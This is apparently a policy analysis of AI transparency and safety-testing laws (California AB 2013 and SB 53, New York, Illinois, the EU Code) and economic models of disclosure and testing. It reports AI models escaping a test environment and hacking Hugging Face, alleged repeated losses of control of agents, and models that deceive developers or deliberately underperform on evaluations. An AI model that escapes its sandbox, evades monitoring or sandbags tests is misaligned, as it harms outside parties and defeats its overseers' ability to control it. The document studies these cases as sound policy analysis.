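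Lower courts have sometimes found that companies could expect their trade secrets to be protected even though the government had never promised it. In 2002 a federal appeals court rejected a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of tobacco products. Hattingh explains that the court relied on a long legal tradition of letting tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret. He warns that broad trade secret exemptions in early AI laws could create the same expectation among AI developers and make stricter laws harder to pass later.

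AB 2013 covers older systems, so it matters when Harrow bought its archive. If Harrow bought it in 2022, it could argue that no law then required it to reveal its sources. That argument is much weaker if Harrow bought the archive in 2026, because it knew about the law before spending the money.

xAI did not get that far. It called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" in its complaint, as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. But in March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court in Los Angeles found the company's account too abstract. xAI had argued that differences between datasets matter to competition, without alleging that its own datasets or cleaning methods were unusual. The judge accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, so xAI may do better if it gives specific evidence later. It would have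 to describe its secrets to the court to do so, though courts can keep such evidence under seal.

### When a disclosure is compelled speech

The First Amendment limits government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. A company can therefore object to a disclosure law even if the law reveals no secret. The result depends largely on which of three tests a court applies:

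- The most lenient applies to purely factual, uncontroversial information about a company's product. Government needs only a reasonable connection to a legitimate purpose, and the duty must not be unduly burdensome.
- Intermediate scrutiny, which a court might also apply to a licence, covers other rules on commercial speech, which is roughly speech about a sale. Here the law must go no further than necessary.
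- Strict scrutiny can apply when the compelled statement is not commercial.

xAI wanted strict scrutiny. Judge Bernal began by noting that AB 2013 makes developers speak directly to the public instead of reporting to government. According to PPC Land, a 2025 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and its neighbours, generally requires strict scrutiny for such laws unless the speech is commercial. He found that the summaries probably are commercial speech, because they help people decide which AI system to use, and so he applied intermediate scrutiny.

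xAI replied that no consumer could usefully judge a model from facts about its datasets. The judge found this hard to believe, but he also had too little evidence to decide whether the law demanded more than necessary. He concluded that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning its free speech claim. That was not enough for a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law during the case. He also rejected, for now, xAI's complaint that terms such as "dataset" were too vague, because the company used that word freely in its own papers.

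California's narrow victory rests on the claim that consumers will use the summaries. The evidence on compulsory disclosures gives some reason to doubt that. A fuller record could help xAI if it showed that hardly anyone reads the summaries, or help the state if it showed that reviewers and journalists pass the information on to consumers. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which describes a brief supporting the state, argues for a more relaxed standard for accurate information about commercial products.

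The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. As of 28 November the court had not published a decision. It is considering only whether to suspend AB 2013 for xAI during the case, so even a ruling for the company would not settle whether the law is constitutional. Meanwhile, the duty to publish remains in force.

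A law requiring developers to disclose a model's intended behaviour could be harder to defend in court than one requiring disclosure about data. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit sided with X, Musk's social network, in its challenge to another Californian law, which required social media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The judges applied strict scrutiny because the reports would reveal a company's opinions on controversial subjects. A duty to publish whatever behaviour document a developer already has would be easier to defend than a duty to explain its policy on political topics.

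### AI that helps to build the next model

DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed in October 2026 that developers disclose how they use AI to develop new models. ARI had published a detailed scheme for such disclosure in August, in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). That scheme would cover developers that have started training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

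ARI borrows its timetable from the Securities and Exchange Commission's rules for public companies. Each developer would file a confidential report every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a material change. The reports would rely mainly on figures that an inspector could check, such as the share of computing power that goes to AI working on its own, supplemented by estimates of how many hours of human research the AI had replaced.

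The reports would also cover human oversight. Developers would have to state what share of the AI's work a person examines, and whether reviewers can step in before the company uses the work. Suppose that Harrow's AI agents make 4,000 changes a week to its training software, and 20 reviewers can each check 50 properly, so that they examine 25 per cent of the changes. If the agents' output rises to 16,000 and Harrow hires nobody, the share falls to about 6 per cent. Officials would see that human control was weakening before Harrow had released anything.

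But compute shares could be misleading. An AI system that chooses which experiments to run may use little computing power and still affect the research more than thousands of agents that fix minor bugs. ARI would leave the detailed measurement rules to the regulator, which would need to watch for this.

ARI argues that the filings would also provide evidence on whether AI research done by AI leads to runaway progress or soon stalls. Developers hold most of that evidence today and have commercial reasons to keep it private. A bipartisan House bill from August would instead give federal evaluators a better view of models' ability to do AI research on their own, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* (2026). Officials would need both tests of ability and reports on use, because a model may be able to do more of a company's research than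 the company lets it do.

ARI's scheme would not penalise developers merely for truthful disclosures, though a filing could lead to an inspection or stricter reporting. Developers also could not avoid disclosing bad results by declining to measure, because they would have to produce the required figures and keep the records behind them.

### Public or confidential?

The best audience differs for each kind of information.

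| Information | Who needs it most | What to publish | What to give only to officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Copyright owners, people whose data it includes, researchers | Large sources by name, and a way to search for a particular work | Full lists, proportions and cleaning methods |
| Training compute | Officials | A rough range | The exact figure |
| Techniques | Safety researchers and officials | Choices that affect how far to trust safety tests and monitors | The full method |
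| Intended behaviour | Users, journalists, researchers | The developer's own document | Details that would help people get round safeguards |
| AI's role in AI development | Officials | A summary of human oversight | Compute shares, review rates and sudden changes |

The case for publication is strongest for data sources, since a copyright owner cannot act on a list that only an agency can read, and weakest for techniques, because competitors would gain more than the public. Confidential filing also reduces both legal risks. A secret keeps most of its value if officials protect it, and a report to government avoids the rule on direct public disclosure that Judge Bernal had to consider.

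Some federal bills already separate what developers must tell regulators from what they must tell the public. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, introduced in the House in March 2026, would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set both requirements. The information would include a summary of the training data and how the developer trained the model, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026). The law firm Alston & Bird notes that fully open-source models would be exempt. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* that senators prepared a separate measure in September under which the FTC would enforce disclosure by certain AI companies.

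If developers disclose confidentially, outsiders cannot tell whether officials have read the filings or acted on them. ARI proposes that the government publish an annual report combining the companies' figures, and that developers publish summaries on safety and oversight. Combined figures protect secrets poorly when few companies file. If only two developers reported, each could subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's.

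## What the law requires developers to reveal about safety tests

The wording of a disclosure law determines whether a developer can avoid disclosing test results by not testing. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to publish some information about their safety tests, and the European Union has more demanding rules. As of December 2026, only the Californian and European rules are in force.

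### Four sets of rules

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the three state laws follow one template. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put most of their duties on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A smaller company that releases a frontier model must publish a few basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, but need not publish anything about its tests.

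AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces California's law. New York followed that law closely when it amended its own, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Illinois added an outside audit in SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois details below come from the engrossed bill, which predates final passage, but Latham & Watkins (2026) give the same penalties and audit date for the act that the governor signed in July.

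The European rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The AI Act imposes the legal duties, and developers can sign the Code as a way of meeting them. Those that do not sign must comply with the Act in another way.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
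| Must the developer test? | Only as its own safety framework provides | Only as its own safety framework provides | Only as its own safety framework provides, with a yearly outside audit | Yes, and usually with outside evaluators too |
| Must it reveal results? | Summaries | Summaries | Summaries and the audit report | All relevant results, with methods and samples |
| To whom? | The public; a state emergency office for internal use | The public; a state financial regulator for internal use | The public; a state emergency agency for internal use | The AI Office; a summary for the public where needed to assess or reduce the risk |
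| When? | By release; normally every three months for internal use | By release; normally every three months for internal use | By release; normally every three months for internal use; audit report within 30 days of receipt | By release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases |
| What may it redact? | Trade secrets and matters of cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The same | The same, but the auditor sees everything | For the AI Office, only what national security law requires |
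| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None in the Code; the AI Act sets penalties |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

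DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) is the source for California's starting date. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the European Commission has had the power since August 2026 to demand information, get access to models and order recalls. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

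### When testing less means disclosing less

Under SB 53, a large developer that releases a new frontier model must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, but only for assessments conducted under its own safety framework. For models in internal use, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk, so a developer that has made no assessment has nothing to send.

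Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a company has a reason to skip a risk assessment, or do it less rigorously, if its duty to report depends on the assessment and the law sets no minimum for it.

SB 53 indirectly requires large developers to test, because they must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. Suppose that Harrow, the imaginary developer, earns more than $500 million a year and its framework promises a simulated network attack before each release. If Harrow skips the attack, it has no result to disclose, but it has broken its own framework and could owe up to $1 million. Harrow probably could not avoid the duty to test by promising no tests, since the framework must describe how it assesses whether a model has dangerous abilities.

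Harrow could promise less, however, because the law lets a developer change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Harrow could drop the simulated attack on 1 March, release the model on 10 March and publish the new framework and its justification on 31 March. Journalists and customers might object, but the state would have little ground for a penalty. Even for an outright breach, the penalty is small. At $1 million, it is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large.

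New York's wording is slightly stricter. California requires a developer to explain how it "approaches" each subject in the framework, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York's wording may make it harder for a developer to promise testing in terms so vague that nobody can tell whether it broke the promise.

Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, checks whether the developer has complied with the law and with its own framework, and describes any material deviation. The developer must then publish the report, with redactions. If Harrow had skipped the promised attack, the auditor should notice the missing records, and the public could read about it.

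Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. However, the auditor does not have to test the model, and it compares Harrow's conduct with a framework that Harrow wrote. A developer that promised two weak tests and ran both would pass. The audit is also annual, so a model released just after one audit could be on sale for most of a year before the next.

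The European Code makes it much harder to avoid disclosure by not testing. Signatories "will conduct at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" before they put a model on the market, and lighter ones at set points during development. A signatory that skips the tests breaks its commitments even if it has nothing to report. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a minimum standard far beyond current industry practice.

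Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators, with two exceptions. The first covers a model no more dangerous than one the developer already understands well. To qualify, the developer must run light benchmarks, find scores no higher than the older model's and know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. The second applies if the developer searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

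A developer could still get a reassuring score by testing badly, giving the model poor tools or too few attempts. To prevent this, the Code tells signatories to work at least as hard to draw out a model's abilities as a likely attacker would, and to guard against models that deliberately underperform. It suggests that evaluators need at least 20 business days for most risks, which is a long time for a company that releases models every few months.

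Developers must also give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. In Harrow's test, the model took over the simulated network in four attempts out of ten. If Harrow handed over records of five attempts chosen at random, there would be about a 98 per cent chance that at least one showed a takeover. If the model had succeeded in 4 attempts out of 100, that chance would be about 19 per cent. Five samples are therefore a poor check on rare behaviour, although the AI Office may ask for more.

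### How much choice developers keep

The state laws let developers choose their own tests. A developer's framework must address catastrophic risk, which has the same thresholds as in the FRONTIER Act (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage). The harm must come from a single incident involving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. Within these limits, Harrow decides which abilities to measure, what score should cause concern and whether to hire outsiders. It could, for example, replace the simulated attack with a written quiz on computer security.

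Harrow also has some freedom in how it reports, because none of the three laws specifies how detailed a summary must be. It might have to reveal that the model performed well in simulated attacks, but perhaps not that the model succeeded four times out of ten. It could withhold the method for getting past its safeguard on cybersecurity grounds. It would then have to describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely could, and keep the full text for five years.

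Signatories of the European Code have less choice. They must look for a range of risks and always examine four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation, which the state laws do not mention. They can still choose among question sets, simulations, attempts to break the safeguards and other methods, as long as these suit the risk and are state of the art. The Code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, beyond best practice. A developer and the AI Office could easily disagree about which methods meet that standard at a given time.

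A good reason not to write particular tests into a statute is that they can quickly go out of date. The AI Security Institute moved on from its first simulated company network within months, so a law that named that network would already be outdated. A general standard such as the Code's avoids this problem, but only if officials know enough to apply it.

### The case for these duties

California's legislature found that the main developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all reported consistently or in enough detail. It concluded that government and the public needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The cost of complying should be modest for a company that already writes system cards. A legal minimum also stops a competitor from gaining an advantage by publishing less.

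When critics ask for more evidence before government regulates AI, supporters also point out that developers hold most of it, in their test results and records of what models did inside the company. If government waits for proof of danger without requiring anyone to report, it will see only what developers choose to reveal, and it may first learn of a serious problem from a disaster. Arnold and Llerena apply this argument to incidents, writing that a reporting duty exists to produce information, so it makes little sense to require proof of the danger before a report is due.

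This argument is persuasive however dangerous one thinks AI is, because someone who expects the risks to be small should also want data that could show it. It supports a duty to report much better than it supports a licence, because a licence restricts developers before the evidence has been gathered.

Disclosure works only if the reports are informative and reach people who can use them, and the state laws are weak on both counts. SB 53 is meant to standardise reporting, but each developer chooses its own tests, so readers cannot easily compare results between companies. Illinois requires summaries that a computer can read, which helps with the format, but the tests still differ.

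Arnold and Llerena also complain that some states restrict what their officials can share about internal use. California and Illinois expressly let officials send incident reports to the federal government but have no such provision for summaries of internal-use risk. New York lets its officials share both.

The European AI Office receives much fuller information and needs experts to read it. When the Commission published the Code, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter called for the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

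### Liability for false statements

All three state laws forbid frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. The laws also forbid large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own frameworks. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, and only large developers face them, although the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller developers.

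Suppose Harrow's model succeeds in four of ten attempts to take over a simulated network, and Harrow writes that it "failed most attempts". The statement is true but could well be misleading, because the four successes matter more. If Harrow had instead reported a low score caused by a hidden fault in the test, it would have a good defence, provided it had taken reasonable care. If it had announced that the danger was low without running any test, it would struggle to show that the statement was reasonable. The rule therefore gives a company that wants to advertise its safety a reason to test.

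Critics can object that such liability makes companies say less. An attorney general can look for a mistake in any figure in a system card, and there may be hundreds. Nobody can sue over a sentence that a company never published, so a cautious lawyer will cut specific claims and keep vague ones.

Harrow cannot protect itself by publishing nothing, because other clauses require a large developer to publish its framework and summaries of its assessments. The maximum penalty is the same whether a document is missing, inadequate or false.

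This reply explains why Harrow must publish a summary, but not why it would publish a detailed one. SB 53 encourages developers to go beyond the minimum but doesn't require it, so each extra figure adds some legal risk without any legal benefit. System cards now contain much more than the law requires, and liability is more likely to discourage this voluntary detail than the required summary. The good-faith defence reduces the effect, though a company may still want to avoid proving its good faith in court. The European Code allows less vagueness because developers must give the AI Office their results as well as their methods.

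Vague frameworks also cause problems, as an early dispute shows. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI denied it and said the wording of its framework had been ambiguous, according to Fortune (2026). California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. If ambiguity works as a defence, developers will have a reason to write ambiguous frameworks, and the duty to comply with them will be weaker.

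### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI (2026) revealed in a post on 21 July that its models were responsible.

Since the New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect, the only state reporting duty that could apply was California's. A frontier developer there must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. All three states define a critical safety incident as one of four events:

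- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

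Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so only the last of these could apply. Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. They think it is unclear whether the models deceived OpenAI or merely used every means they could find to complete the task. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exception for tests probably does not apply. They consider the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest part to establish, because a break-in with little damage falls far short of mass injury or a billion-dollar loss.

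California would have a reasonable argument on that last point, because the definition of catastrophic risk mentions both cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and this incident was a small example of each. But a company with 15 days to decide whether to file a report should not have to settle a difficult legal question first.

California would have learned little even from a compulsory report. SB 53's reporting form covers the event's date, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI voluntarily revealed more, adding a week after its first post that the models had also got into a small number of accounts on other services, and that one of the models was a research prototype never meant for release. In August it published a 38-page technical report (MLex, *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging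 Face hack*, 2026). Before that report came out, Arnold and Llerena listed what officials would need to know, including how long OpenAI took to notice the breach and whether it had seen similar incidents before. California's reporting duty does not require a developer to answer either question.

SB 53 also requires developers to publish test results, but only once they release a model, so this duty would not have covered the prototype. The regular summaries it requires of internal-use risk would have covered the prototype only if OpenAI had assessed that risk.

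The European Code is better suited to such a case. It requires a developer to file an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, even if no one was injured, and it lists cyberattacks as an example. It applies during development as well as after release. A developer may also have to update its report on a model after a near miss. New York could improve its rules without a new statute, because the RAISE Act lets officials consider additional reporting requirements, including what a developer must reveal after an incident.

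In August OpenAI asked California for a stronger law, although it had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. It wanted the state to require developers to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents such as break-ins, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Like a requirement to test, this would force companies to find out what their models were doing. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the expense could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but that the precautions might still be necessary.

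On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under a different law, the state's rules against unfair and unlawful business practices (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Bonta blames the attack on a lack of safeguards and accuses the company of deceiving the public about it (CalMatters, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these claims yet. If the figure is right, most of those events probably fell outside SB 53's definition of an incident, because they would have caused no injury and might have involved no deception.

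Arnold and Llerena warned in July that under a voluntary system, companies that offer information "will be subjected to greater scrutiny" than less cooperative ones. The state laws do little to change that. They keep incident reports out of public records but do not stop an attorney general from using a report against the company that filed it. By contrast, under the European Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

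## Why a duty to disclose could reduce testing

The deterrence claim, that a duty to disclose safety test results leads firms to test less, holds for a particular test only if four things are true:

1. The developer is free to skip the test.
2. The law would make it reveal the result, and it doubts that it could hide a bad one.
3. Customers or officials would treat a failed test more harshly than a missing one.
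4. The damage from a published failure outweighs the developer's other reasons for testing, such as the chance to repair a fault.

A duty to disclose deters a test only if the developer would have run it had it been free to keep the result private. Even if the duty deters some tests, the public may still know more overall, because it learns the bad results of the tests that developers still run.

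Economists have argued since the 1980s that a duty to disclose could reduce testing of ordinary products. Arnold and Llerena make a narrower version of this argument about AI when they warn about skipped risk assessments. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises California's law for doing too little, not for discouraging tests.

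Anthropic made almost the opposite prediction when it supported SB 53. IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* reports its warning that, without the law, developers might "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs in order to compete". Both predictions could be right, because a disclosure duty can stop developers from competing by publishing less and still leave each of them better off running fewer tests.

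### Why silence usually gives a firm away

Suppose five firms sell electric heaters, and each has tested its own. The heaters score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 on a safety scale from 0 to 100. A firm can prove its score but does not have to. Buyers know the range of scores and pay more for a safer heater.

Suppose five firms have safety test scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. If they all kept quiet, buyers would assume the average score of 50, so the firms with 90 and 70 would publish. Buyers would then expect the other three to average 30, so the firm with 50 would publish too. They would expect the last two to average 20, so the firm with 30 would follow, and buyers could work out that the only silent firm scored 10. Economists call this process unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each described it in 1981. It implies that a disclosure duty is unnecessary when everyone knows that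 the firms have results.

If the market also includes five firms that have not tested their heaters, and those heaters would also score 50 on average, the firms with 90, 70 and 50 still publish. The five untested firms and the two with the worst scores stay silent. Those seven average about 41, so the firm with 30 would lose sales by publishing, and unravelling stops. Wong, Yang and Zhukov (2024), in *Optimal Disclosure Mandate in Supply Chains*, trace this exception to work that Ronald Dye published in 1985.

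Firms that have run no tests would like to prove that they are hiding nothing, but it is hard to prove that a test never took place. A private auditor can search only the files a firm shows it, whereas a government can issue subpoenas and question employees under oath.

### What a test is worth to a firm

Those examples did not explain why some firms had tested and others had not. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) let each firm decide whether to test. Each firm makes a different product. At first, neither the firm nor its buyers know the product's expected harm, h, which is the chance of an accident multiplied by the cost of the accident. They know only how likely each value of h is. The firm can pay for a test that reveals h exactly, and it can prove the result to buyers. Testing costs more for some firms than for others, and buyers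 cannot see a firm's testing cost or whether it has tested. They buy if the product is worth at least its price plus the harm they expect from it.

Some invented numbers show how the model works. Each heater firm has 100 potential buyers, who value a heater at amounts spread evenly between $0 and $100. Heaters cost nothing to make. The expected harm is either $20 or $60 per heater, with equal probability, and buyers bear all of it.

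When disclosure is mandatory, buyers know that a silent firm has not tested, so they assume the average harm of $40. An untested firm does best by charging $30, selling 30 heaters and earning $900. A firm that tests and finds the low risk can charge $40 and sell 40 heaters, earning $1,600. If it finds the high risk, it must say so, and it does best by selling 20 heaters at $20, earning $400. A tested firm therefore earns $1,000 on average, $100 more than an untested one, so the test is worth $100.

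In general, the value of a test is E[π(h)] − π(E[h]), where π(h) is the firm's profit when buyers believe the harm is h, and E stands for an average. This value is positive because a firm that has tested can adjust its price to what it has learned.

When disclosure is voluntary, a tested firm publishes its result if the risk is low and withholds it if the risk is high. Suppose half the firms test. Out of every four firms, one publishes a good result, one withholds a bad result and two have not tested. Buyers cannot tell the three firms that publish nothing apart, so they expect harm of about $47 from each, the average of $60, $40 and $40. A firm that publishes nothing earns about $711. A tested firm earns $1,600 half the time and $711 the other half, or about $1,156 on average, so the test is worth about $444.

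In the general model, buyers expect harm s from a firm that publishes no test result. This s must satisfy s = qE[h] + (1 − q)E[h | h ≥ s], where q is the share of these firms that have not tested. A firm that has tested publishes only if the harm h it found is below s. The test earns it an extra π(h) − π(s) if it publishes and nothing if it doesn't.

Testing is worth more to a firm when disclosure is voluntary than when it is mandatory, for two reasons. A tested firm earns more, $1,156 instead of $1,000, because it can hide bad results. An untested firm earns less, $711 instead of $900, because buyers suspect it of hiding something. A disclosure duty removes that suspicion, so a firm loses less by not testing.

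Suppose half the firms can test for $120 and the other half for $700. If disclosure is voluntary, the firms that can test for $120 do so. Mandatory disclosure deters them, so no firm tests.

The duty may still be the better policy. If welfare is what buyers gain from their heaters, minus the harm and the cost of testing, then in this example it is $1,350 per firm under mandatory disclosure and $1,340 under voluntary disclosure. Voluntary disclosure produces more information, but buyers unknowingly pay too much for dangerous heaters and avoid some untested ones they should buy. But if every firm could test for $120, they would all test under voluntary disclosure, unravelling would expose the dangerous heaters, and welfare would rise to $1,380.

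Polinsky and Shavell prove that either rule can be better, but they found no simple condition for telling which. A disclosure duty could therefore backfire, but their result gives no reason to presume that it will. They also note that if government could control testing perfectly, it should require disclosure as well. In practice its control is incomplete. For example, American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one.

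### How liability changes the incentive

Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for an accident only if it took less care than the law requires. Polinsky and Shavell assume that courts set the required care at the ideal level and that firms choose their precautions before they test. Firms then take exactly that much care because it is cheaper than paying damages, so courts never hold them liable. Because buyers still bear the harm that careful manufacture cannot prevent, the results are the same as with no liability.

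Real lawsuits are less predictable. A court might decide that a careful developer would have run the test, which gives developers a reason to run it. But a plaintiff might use a failed test to show that the developer knew of the danger, which gives developers a reason not to test, even if no law requires them to publish the results. The model leaves out both effects.

Under strict liability, the firm pays for the harm however careful it was. Buyers know they will be compensated, so they stop worrying about the risk. A firm that finds the low risk treats the $20 of expected damages as a production cost, charges $60 and sells 40 heaters. A firm that finds the high risk charges $80 and sells 20. Their profits are again $1,600 and $400, while an untested firm earns $900. The test is worth $100 whether or not the law requires disclosure.

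Strict liability therefore ends the conflict between disclosure and testing, but it does so by reducing the value of a test under voluntary disclosure, without raising it under mandatory disclosure. Its advantage is that a firm that finds a high risk raises its price, so bad news affects sales even if the firm tells nobody. A strictly liable firm may even want to publish bad news if customers can prevent accidents by taking care and the law denies compensation to those who don't.

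Many victims of frontier AI would be outsiders, and this model does not cover harm to them. The owner of a hacked network, for example, may never have bought anything from the developer. If all the harm from a heater fell on neighbours who could not sue, buyers would ignore it, and the firm would earn $2,500 whatever the test result.

| Who bears the harm | Value of a test, mandatory disclosure | Value of a test, voluntary disclosure |
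|---|---|---|
| Buyers, with no liability | $100 | $444 |
| Buyers, under the negligence rule | $100 | $444 |
| The firm, strictly liable to buyers | $100 | $100 |
| Neighbours, with no liability | $0 | $0 |
| The firm, strictly liable to neighbours | $100 | $100 |

When outsiders bear the harm, liability does increase testing, because it raises the value of testing to the firm from nothing to $100. Without liability, the firm has no commercial reason to test for the danger, so there is no testing for a disclosure duty to deter.

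This works only if the firm can pay. In *Uncertain product risk, information acquisition, and product liability*, Friehe and Schulte study how liability and government approval together affect a firm's decision to learn about its product's risks, and find that a firm may test too little when it is not fully liable for the harm. Harrow, the imaginary developer, is in that position because the disaster it risks would cost far more than it could pay. A test that led it to prevent the disaster would therefore be worth much more to the public than to Harrow.

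Friehe and Schulte also find that firms may test too much, even when they are fully liable. This can happen when a test raises a firm's profit by more than it benefits society. For instance, if every heater firm could test for $500 and disclosure were voluntary, all of them would test to avoid suspicion, and the tests would cost far more than the information was worth.

The European Union will soon apply strict liability to software more widely. Its revised Product Liability Directive takes effect on 9 December 2026, according to *5 Risks For US Cos. From New EU Product Liability Directive* (Campbell and Fields, 2026). Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive Responding to Software, AI and Complex Supply Chains* (2026) notes that the directive will give plaintiffs in every member state a procedure for obtaining evidence. A&O Shearman's *Update on product liability law* explains that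 courts may order a company to hand over technical documents and will presume its product was defective if it refuses. Plaintiffs will also need less proof in complex cases, particularly about how an AI system works.

Under the directive, unlike in the model, a company is liable only for harm from a defect. A developer's own test records could help a plaintiff prove a defect, so the new procedure gives a cautious lawyer some reason to discourage tests. But courts will presume a defect if a product breaks mandatory safety requirements. If courts count a compulsory safety test among those requirements, skipping the test would be riskier than running it.

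### A small market of AI developers

A simpler example makes it easier to change one assumption at a time. Suppose many developers are each about to release a model. A developer's profit, in millions of dollars, is 100 times the probability the public assigns to its model being safe. That probability starts at 0.6, the true share of safe models. A test shows for certain whether a model is safe. The test costs $20 million for half the developers and $80 million for the other half.

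Under mandatory disclosure, an untested model earns $60 million. A tested one earns $100 million with probability 0.6 and nothing with probability 0.4, which also averages $60 million. Testing adds nothing to expected profit, so nobody tests. The heater firms gained something by adjusting their prices, but here profit rises linearly with the public's belief, so the possible gain and loss from testing cancel out.

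Suppose that, under voluntary disclosure, only the half of developers with lower testing costs test. Out of every 100 developers, 30 publish a pass, 20 hide a failure and 50 have not tested. Of the 70 silent developers, 30 have safe models, so the public puts the probability that a silent developer's model is safe at 30/70, or about 0.43, and each silent developer earns about $43 million. A developer that tests earns $100 million with probability 0.6 and $43 million otherwise, about $77 million on average. Testing is therefore worth about $34 million, which is more than the $20 million it costs the cheaper half and less than the $80 million it costs the rest, so only the cheaper half tests. The public learns that 30 of the 100 models are safe, whereas it would have learned nothing under the disclosure duty.

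Developers in this market would prefer the duty to disclose, because under it each earns $60 million without testing. Under voluntary disclosure, untested developers earn $43 million and tested ones earn $57 million after paying for the test. Tests move sales from one developer to another without increasing the total, so the industry loses what it spends on them. A developer's support for a disclosure law is therefore weak evidence that the law will lead to more testing.

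A duty to reveal whether a test took place would also make the test worth nothing. A developer that had not tested could show this and keep its $60 million. If one had tested and then said nothing, everyone would know that it had a result to hide. Wong and colleagues prove a version of this for firms that investigate their suppliers. If a firm starts out knowing nothing about a supplier, it will investigate only if the law lets it keep both its efforts and its findings private. They measure success by how much the market learns, without subtracting the cost of investigating.

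### When officials catch only some of the silence

In both examples, the disclosure duty worked perfectly. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) instead models an agency that inspects firms and fines those it catches hiding a result. The public is still suspicious of a firm that publishes no result, but becomes more trusting if inspectors have looked and reported nothing, especially if the inspectors are good. This trust makes having no results more profitable, while the fine increases the risk of having bad ones. Enforcement therefore discourages testing even when it is too weak to stop firms from hiding results.

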